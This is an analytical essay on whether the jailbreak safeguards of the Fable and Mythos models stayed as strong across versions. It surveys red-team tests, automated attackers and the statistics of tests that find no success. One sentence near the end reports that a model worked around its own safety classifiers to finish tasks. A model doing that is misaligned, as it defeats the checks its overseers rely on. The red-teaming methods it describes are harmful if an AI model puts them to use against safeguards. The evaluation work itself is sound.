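In the system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and universal, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. If only an expert team could find such a jailbreak, and the team kept it secret, it would score lower on discoverability and might not be rated critical. Someone could therefore still be able to do serious damage even if testers found no critical jailbreak.

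### Who tested which version

Some testers worked for Anthropic or under contract to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared Fable with other companies' models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Version | Testers | Scale | Result | Comparison with earlier safeguards |
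|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, before launch | Participants in a bug bounty | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | None, since this was the first Fable |
| Fable 5, July safeguards | CAISI | Not stated | Very strong | CAISI tested both sets |
| Fable 5, July | FAR.AI | Cost to an attacker, in dollars | Held | None, only with rival models |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's automated attacker | Eight runs per model | About as robust as Fable 5 | Both versions faced it |
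| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable alone | Same tasks as for Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use | Same tasks as for Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 code files and 200 questions | No working exploits, and useful answers to two questions | None reported |

A bug bounty rewards outsiders who find flaws and report them. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so the bounty had not produced one by then. The company expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, each of which unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. It also thought it was probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks.

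People have since got past Fable's safeguards in limited ways. After the model's return, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks. It also began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### The July tests

CAISI's test has an advantage over most of the others because the agency examined the safeguards both before and after the July change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic, whose product was being tested, reported only this description, without a success rate or a number of hours.

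CAISI gave the older safeguards the same praise, although Amazon's researchers had already found a way past them. Its praise therefore doesn't rule out a known bypass, as long as the bypass is minor. The praise also can't show whether the new version was any stronger, or by how much, beyond the one technique that Anthropic had trained it to stop.

FAR.AI measured the strength of four models' safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Its testers got such help from xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not from Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

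Cost is a useful measure because it includes failed attempts. A jailbreak that works once in 1,000 tries may be cheap if each try costs a cent, but very expensive if each takes an hour of an expert's time. Someone with more money could still break a model that withstood the test, so the result gives no upper limit on the strength of Fable 5's safeguards.

FAR.AI's test is probably the best evidence in the table that Fable 5 was unusually hard to jailbreak, because FAR.AI tested rival models under the same conditions and some of them failed. If it had tested only Fable 5, weak attacks could have explained the result. FAR.AI published the results on 29 July, nine days before Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, so they don't apply directly to the biology safeguards on later versions.

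FAR.AI also argued that advanced AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere for $300 has little reason to attack Fable. This supports Anthropic's decision to measure how much capability Fable adds over other tools, but it also means Fable's safeguards matter most for tasks that only the strongest models can do.

### Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1

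For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested coverage separately from resistance to jailbreaks. It took harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk groups of cybersecurity work and counted how many the classifiers flagged. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they flagged essentially all of the examples.

This is the desired result, but a saturated test can no longer show improvement. It could also miss a small decline, because two classifiers that both score close to 100% may perform quite differently on the harder examples that someone trying to deceive a classifier will look for.

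Anthropic tested resistance with an automated attacker it calls rewind-attacker. The attacker is a language model without safeguards, instructed to act like a human tester who wants help with a cyberattack. It can send the protected model up to 400 requests. The attacker is told when a request is blocked, and it can then change its approach.

Each attempt takes place in a sealed-off computer environment and has a specific goal, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom, moving stolen data out or exploiting a real vulnerability. A program then checks whether the attacker reached the goal. This is stricter than judging whether an answer sounds dangerous, since a model can produce alarming text that doesn't work.

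Anthropic had changed the test since its earlier reports, removing two tasks that no longer worked, adding seven and replacing the model that checks for cheating by the attacker. It then ran the new version on Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Without this rerun, the changes to the test might have caused a difference between the two Fables' results. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was "comparably robust" to Fable 5.

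This is the most direct evidence for equal strength from the Fable tests, because both versions faced the same kind of attacker with the same goals. It has two main weaknesses. With eight runs per model, chance variation could hide a modest difference. Anthropic also trained its cybersecurity classifiers on attacks from its own automated red-teamers. If those red-teamers resemble rewind-attacker, the classifiers may do better on this test than against an outside attacker who uses different methods.

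The test is harsher than real life in one respect, because most attackers don't have a highly capable model without safeguards to plan their attempts. But they may keep trying for longer than the test program, which has to stop after 400 requests.

### Outside tests of Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs gave its testers sandboxed tasks that each required reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. They reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one involved only finding and repairing a flaw, which its rules allow.

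Of the other ten sessions, six produced no working exploit. Four did, but only with the help of a second, less capable model, which supplied the most important steps. Anthropic judged that Fable contributed only work that Anthropic permits, and said it expected weaker models to do about as well without Fable.

That last point is an expectation, which Anthropic could have tested by having the weaker model attempt the same tasks alone. If it had failed, that would have shown that Fable contributed something, even though each of Fable's answers was within the rules. The four sessions also took a lot of manual work, and each approach suited only one task, so they would score low on ease of weaponisation and breadth.

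The number of breaks in this result depends on how a break is defined. There were four working exploits, but the count is zero if it includes only exploits that Fable produced alone. It would probably also be zero if it included only answers that Anthropic had meant to block. If Anthropic permits more kinds of work in a later version, fewer answers will count as breaks under this last definition, even if attackers get the same help.

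10a Labs, which had also attacked Fable 5's safeguards, tested Fable 5.1 with both automated and manual prompts. It found the model consistently restrictive on cybersecurity tasks and got no output from it that an attacker could weaponize.

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested Fable 5.1 with tasks it had created independently. It used an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains on various strategies, including real attacks from its public competitions. Because Shade came from outside Anthropic, the test partly addresses the worry that Anthropic's classifiers had learned to stop Anthropic's own attacker.

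In one part of the test, Shade gave Fable 24 code files, each with a known vulnerability. Fable produced no working exploits. It identified flaws and sometimes wrote an input to demonstrate one, but the September rules allow both. In the other part, Shade tried to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

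All these tests of Fable 5.1 concern cybersecurity. Anthropic's August check of the biology classifier, which Fable 5.1 kept, measured coverage, not resistance to attempts to deceive it. Public evidence of resistance to jailbreaks is therefore more limited for biology than for cybersecurity.

### Equal resistance on a more capable model

One of Anthropic's tests shows how much more useful a jailbreak of a newer model may be to an attacker. Each model had to write exploits for known flaws in an old version of Firefox. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98%), compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5.

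The test left out some of Firefox's protections, so these rates don't show how often attacks would succeed against real users. But they indicate what the model could do for someone who got past the classifiers completely.

Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Opus 5 either, although Opus 5 has looser safeguards than Fable. The same result for two versions of Fable therefore can't show that their safeguards are equally strong, only that neither is known to have had a critical jailbreak.

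### What is known about Fable 5.2

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as before, but doesn't say by what measure. It could mean that rewind-attacker succeeded equally rarely against Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. It could also mean that both versions caught the same share of a fixed list of requests, or that testers again found nothing critical. Only the first would directly compare how well the two versions resist an attacker who adapts.

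The statement also does not make clear whether the old and new safeguards were tested against the same attacks. Anthropic revises its tests between releases. If it compared a new result for Fable 5.2 with an old one for Fable 5.1, a change in the tasks or the grading could hide a weaker classifier or make the new one look weaker when it isn't. In September it avoided this problem by running the revised test on both versions.

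The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, also tested the new model. Mowshowitz's outline of the 5.2 system card lists this testing in the alignment chapter, near the sections on honesty and on escapes from sealed-off test environments. The testing therefore probably examined how the model behaves on its own, rather than how hard it is for a user to get past the classifiers. If so, it is useful evidence about a different risk, but it doesn't support the claim that the safeguards are "as strong as before".

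The September results don't automatically apply to the new version either, because the classifiers, the model or both have changed since then. A change that blocks fewer harmless requests may not affect resistance to jailbreaks, but testers have to attack the new version to find out.

### What a test without a success can prove

If each attempt to get past a classifier is independent and has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When testers see no successes, they can estimate the largest plausible *p* by setting this chance to 5%. The result is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

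If each of Gray Swan's 100 harmful questions counts as one attempt, then after 100 failures the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit is about 12% for its 24 code files, and about 0.045%, or one success in every 2,200 attempts, for 10a Labs' 6,700 prompts.

The same calculation works for hours. If universal jailbreaks are found at random at a constant average rate, 1,000 hours without one are consistent with a rate as high as 3 per 1,000 hours, or about one every 330 hours. Ten people working full time work 400 hours a week. The bug bounty therefore makes it unlikely that one person could find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a few days, but it can't rule out that a small team would need only about a week on average.

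These limits are probably too low, because the attempts in such tests aren't independent. Many of the 6,700 prompts were presumably variations on the same ideas, and if one variation fails, the others are likely to fail too. If the prompts represented only 50 distinct approaches, the limit for a new approach would be about 6%, not 0.045%.

Real attackers learn from each failure and share the methods that work, so their attempts aren't a random sample. They also need to succeed only once, because they can reuse a working jailbreak until the developers fix it. An average success rate over thousands of mostly hopeless attempts is therefore a poor guide to what the best attacker will eventually find.

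The rule of three also shows why finding no jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it may seem that two versions are equally strong. Suppose the old classifier lets through 0.1% of attacks and the new one lets through 1%. If testers make 100 attempts on the new one, there is a 37% chance that they all fail (0.99^100). The testers could then report no successful attacks on either version, even though the new one lets through ten times as many.

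Proving that two versions are similar takes many more attempts. Testers would need about 2,300 independent attempts on each version to have a good chance of noticing that a success rate had doubled from 1% to 2%. An automated attacker can make that many attempts, though not all of them would be independent. Human testers could hardly make that many in 74 hours, but they may find a new kind of attack that an automated attacker would never try.

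### The other layers

Anthropic describes the classifiers as one of several layers of protection, alongside access controls, safety training for the model and monitoring after the fact. It acknowledges that each layer is imperfect but argues that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards.

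The argument is sound if the layers fail for different reasons. If the classifiers stop 99 of every 100 attacks and the model refuses half of the rest, one attack in 200 succeeds. But if the attacks that get past the classifiers also get past the model, one in 100 succeeds. Both layers respond to what the user has written, so they probably share some weaknesses.

One layer can also get weaker while another gets stronger. When Anthropic sent plainly harmful requests through the API with no classifiers running, about 5% of Fable 5.1's answers were unsafe, up from about 3% for Fable 5.

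Anthropic grades this test strictly, and Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 performed almost equally with claude.ai's standing instructions. In longer conversations through the API, however, Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance. Anthropic's reviewers thought it was somewhat more willing to accept a reason that made a harmful request look legitimate. So in September, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers were about as effective as before, while the model's own training offered slightly less protection to developers who supplied no safety instructions.

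Monitoring is more independent of the other layers, because it can connect requests that each looked harmless when they arrived. During Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught a few cases in which the model itself had worked around safety classifiers, apparently to finish a task for the user. This shows that monitoring can find things the classifiers didn't stop, but it usually does so afterwards. It can therefore help Anthropic close an account or repair a classifier, but it can't take back an answer an attacker has already copied.

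## Can blocks fall by half without letting more misuse through?

Blocks can fall by half without letting more misuse through if the classifier gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A company can also halve blocks by making the same classifier less strict, which would look like the same improvement to ordinary users but let more misuse through.

### Moving along the curve or shifting it

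Raising a classifier's threshold makes it block fewer harmless requests but miss more harmful ones. Plotting the share of harmless requests blocked against the share of harmful ones missed at every threshold gives a curve, and changing the threshold only moves the classifier along it. A better classifier has a lower curve, so it can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones.

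Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless requests form a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for harmful requests form one centred on 4. Both curves have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. To miss only 1% of harmful requests, the developers have to set the blocking threshold at 1.67, which is 2.33 below the harmful average. The classifier then also blocks about 4.7% of harmless requests, because they score above the threshold.

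A 55% cut would lower the share of harmless requests blocked to 2.1%, which requires a threshold of 2.03 standard deviations. With the same classifier, that threshold raises the miss rate to about 2.4%. To keep the miss rate at 1%, the developers would need a classifier that separates harmless and harmful requests by about 4.36 standard deviations.

| Classifier | Separation | Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
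|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1.67 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Original, less strict | 4 | 2.03 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Slightly better, less strict | 4.18 | 2.03 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Better, less strict | 4.36 | 2.03 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Better, threshold unchanged | 4.36 | 1.67 | 4.7% | 0.4% |

The last row shows that the developers could have chosen instead to use the better classifier to cut misses by almost two thirds, leaving the number of blocks roughly where it was.

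The block count can't show which of these happened. Suppose users send a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. At the higher threshold, the better classifier blocks about 22,170 requests and the original classifier blocks 14 fewer. Those 14 are harmful requests that got through, and nobody would notice such a small difference because traffic varies from day to day.

Testers could check whether one version misses more harmful requests than the other by deliberately sending such requests to both. They would need roughly 1,300 independent trials on each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% miss rate from a 2.4% one at the usual 5% significance level.

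The test would need fewer trials if it used disguised requests. If a disguise lowers every harmful score by 1, the original classifier misses 9% of disguised requests at the old threshold and 17% at the new one. About 320 trials per version are enough to detect that gap. The better classifier still misses only 9% at the new threshold, provided the disguise works no better on it. A test that uses only plainly harmful requests can therefore fail to detect a loss of strength that matters a good deal against a determined attacker.

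### Later cuts cost more

Loosening a very strict classifier at first unblocks many harmless requests while letting through little extra misuse. In the same example, suppose the threshold starts at 0, so the classifier blocks half of all harmless requests and misses almost nothing harmful. An 85% cut leaves 7.5% of harmless requests blocked and raises the miss rate to 0.5%. A further 40% cut leaves 4.5% blocked and raises the miss rate to 1.1%. Both cuts let through about the same amount of extra misuse, but the first spares 42 harmless requests in every 100 and the second only 3.

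Those are the percentages Anthropic reported for biology in August and November. The real classifiers' scores won't follow neat bell curves, and in August Anthropic retrained its classifier instead of just moving a threshold. Still, it is easier to believe that the August fall didn't weaken the classifier, because in June it was blocking schoolwork that was far from the dangerous material.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the June system card on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic should put avoiding misses first, and argues that the practical alternative to being sent to Opus 5% of the time is using Opus all the time. But it urges Anthropic to cut the 5% to 1% and then 0.1%. Loosening the classifier could not safely do this on its own. In the example, the original classifier would miss about 18% of harmful requests if it blocked only 0.1% of harmless ones. Keeping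 misses at 1% at that rate would require a separation of 5.4.

### Evidence that classifiers can improve

Anthropic's researchers have measured both kinds of error for several designs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype that was very hard to defeat but blocked far too much. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give.

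The team then trained a more practical version, which focused on chemical weapons. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also raised refusals on real claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on a different version, so the paper doesn't show that one system both passed that test and blocked few requests.

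In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues came closer to answering the question in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had people attack four designs and measured how much real traffic each one blocked. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Real traffic blocked | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Jailbreaks per million queries | Relative computing cost |
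|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer (previous generation) | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The design with two classifiers in sequence blocked 51% less real traffic than the previous generation and had a 53% lower rate of high-risk jailbreaks. Anthropic's November claim requires this kind of result, which a change of threshold can't produce because it would have made one of the two numbers worse. The researchers also set the main classifiers in the first three designs to each flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, so the newer designs didn't become harder to defeat by being stricter.

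The jailbreak counts are small, however. If the newer design in the second row were only as strong as the previous design, there would still be about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer jailbreaks in it. Together, the three newer designs had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous design. If they were all equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer designs would occur about 4.5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers also changed the rewards and some of the questions between tests, and the classifiers protected different Claude models.

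Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, but doing so took a lot of effort and automated tools. About 1,700 hours of attacks on the fourth design produced no universal jailbreak.

The paper compares the fourth design's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of 87%. But when the researchers rebuilt the previous design and measured it for the new comparison, it blocked only 0.073%, which makes the fall 32%.

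### How a small improvement halves the blocks

In the invented example, a 55% cut needed only 9% more separation. Combining two detectors that make different mistakes is one way to get that. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their fourth design, which weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. They found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other.

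Suppose two detectors each separate harmless from harmful requests by 4 standard deviations, and the developers average their scores. The gap between the group averages stays the same, but some of the random errors cancel, so the spread shrinks. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the new separation is 4 ÷ √((1 + *r*)/2). With unrelated errors (*r* = 0), it is 5.7. Even with a correlation of 0.68, which means the detectors make many of the same mistakes, it is 4.36, enough for the whole 55% cut with no extra misses.

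Fable 5 already combined a probe with a classifier in June, so that combination can't explain the November fall in blocks by itself. Better training examples could have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues found that rules describing permitted content were essential for limiting over-blocking, and Anthropic applied this lesson in August when it spelled out the benign uses of biology.

Fable's classifiers are harder to improve than the ones in these papers. The research classifiers were built to detect requests for help with weapons, which differ clearly from most of what people ask. Fable's also cover dual-use work, where a researcher and an attacker may send the same request. No classifier that reads only the text can tell those two requests apart, so Anthropic can allow them all, block them all, or find out who is asking.

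An overall block rate can also hide a problem in one field. Cunningham and colleagues noted that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, although all of them blocked the same share of general conversations. A new classifier could therefore block more harmless requests from scientists even if the average user notices no change.

### Allowing a whole category of work

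In September Anthropic let everyone use Fable to search source code for vulnerabilities. A change like this lowers the number of blocks without making the classifier better at detecting misuse. If 300 of every 1,000 blocks had been for such searches, allowing the searches would cut blocks by 30%.

Allowing requests that were once forbidden can make the miss rate look better. Suppose a test contains 1,000 forbidden requests, including 200 searches of source code. The classifier misses 20 of the searches, which are hard to judge, and 8 of the other 800 requests, so its miss rate is 2.8%. Once the rules allow searches, testers remove them from the test. The miss rate drops to 1% (8 of 800), which makes the safeguards look stronger even though Fable now answers the 180 searches it used to block.

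Allowing the searches may still be right. Anthropic argues that finding and reporting flaws does more good than harm, citing a US government position that responsibly disclosing a new vulnerability is nearly always in the national interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used Claude models to find flaws all year. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, and that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

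The argument is weaker for people who don't intend to disclose what they find. It also depends on how unusual the flaws are. In July Anthropic wanted to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. Pogorelec reports that, according to an unnamed security firm, every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If Fable 5.2 finds similar bugs in source code, anyone can now ask it to do some of the work that Anthropic meant to block in July.

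Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, though, and blocking the search on Fable doesn't stop a well-funded attacker from finding it another way. Allowing the search probably does more good than harm for widely used open-source programs, whose maintainers often have little money for security. This is less clear for software that its owners rarely update, because attackers can use a flaw long after a fix is published.

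### Is this a quiet loosening?

After the September release, claudenews (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s safety story is getting harder to trust* that fewer interventions could be real progress or "a quiet loosening of guardrails dressed up as refinement". The post offers no evidence of loosening, but it correctly points out that a fall in false positives doesn't show whether the safeguards have weakened.

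Anthropic's statements give some support to the suspicion that fewer blocks let more misuse through. Axios reported that the company said it had "improved our safeguards" in September, and meant that users would trigger them less often. A company that had only raised the threshold for blocking could say the same. Anthropic had also said in June that Fable's wide safety margin reduced the misuse it missed, so a narrower margin should let more through unless something else improves at the same time.

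Anthropic said of the August change that it had improved the safeguards by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (2026) called the change a loosening, but a rewrite of the safeguards rather than a removal. Both descriptions are fair, since Fable answered many more biology questions while dual-use research stayed blocked.

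The reply is convincing for August, because the new rules explain how the classifier could stop blocking so many harmless questions. In September Anthropic did loosen its cybersecurity rules, but it said so, and the classifier probably improved as well. Anthropic has offered no comparable explanation for November, so the suspicion is harder to dismiss.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards, because customers notice blocked requests but don't see the misuse that the safeguards miss. But it also has a strong reason to avoid weak safeguards. In June, a bypass that it considered minor led to export controls and took Fable offline for almost three weeks. After that, Anthropic is unlikely to knowingly give up much protection just to please programmers. It could still do so by accident if its tests were too small to detect that the miss rate had doubled.

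### Equal safeguards and equal risk

The total risk can change even if Fable 5.2's classifiers miss the same share of harmful requests as before. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that get through, times the average harm each of those does. The strength of the safeguards directly affects only the share that get through.

Each misuse that gets through probably does more harm now, since Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Pogorelec adds that Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, slightly more than Mythos 5.1. On this test, someone who completely bypassed Fable 5.1's safeguards would have had no advantage over using Opus 5.5 with its safeguards bypassed, but with Fable 5.2 they would find about 8 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities than with Opus 5.5. The vulnerabilities were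 already public, so the test may not predict how well the models find new ones.

In biology, graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce teams' work without the model. Mowshowitz quotes estimates of 15 working days for work done with Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. He considered the overall improvement modest, and the low feasibility scores support his view. But an attacker who got the same kind of help would save more time with Mythos 5.2 than with Opus 5.5.

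Attempts at misuse may rise too, because Anthropic cut the price of Fable by a fifth in November and the same budget now buys 25% more text. An attacker limited by money can make more attempts, but one limited by skill or account bans gains little.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. A jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak methods to Opus 4, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They warned that attackers could probably find methods that degrade the answers less. Defenders also use the stronger model to repair software, which leaves fewer flaws for attackers to exploit. And as rival models improve, attackers gain less from jailbreaking Fable.

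Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attempts rise by 25% and each miss does twice as much harm. If the miss rate stays at 1%, expected harm will be 2.5 times as high. The miss rate would have to fall to 0.4% to keep expected harm unchanged. In the earlier example, a classifier that achieved this while blocking only 2.1% of harmless requests would need a separation of about 4.7, compared with 4.36 for a 1% miss rate.
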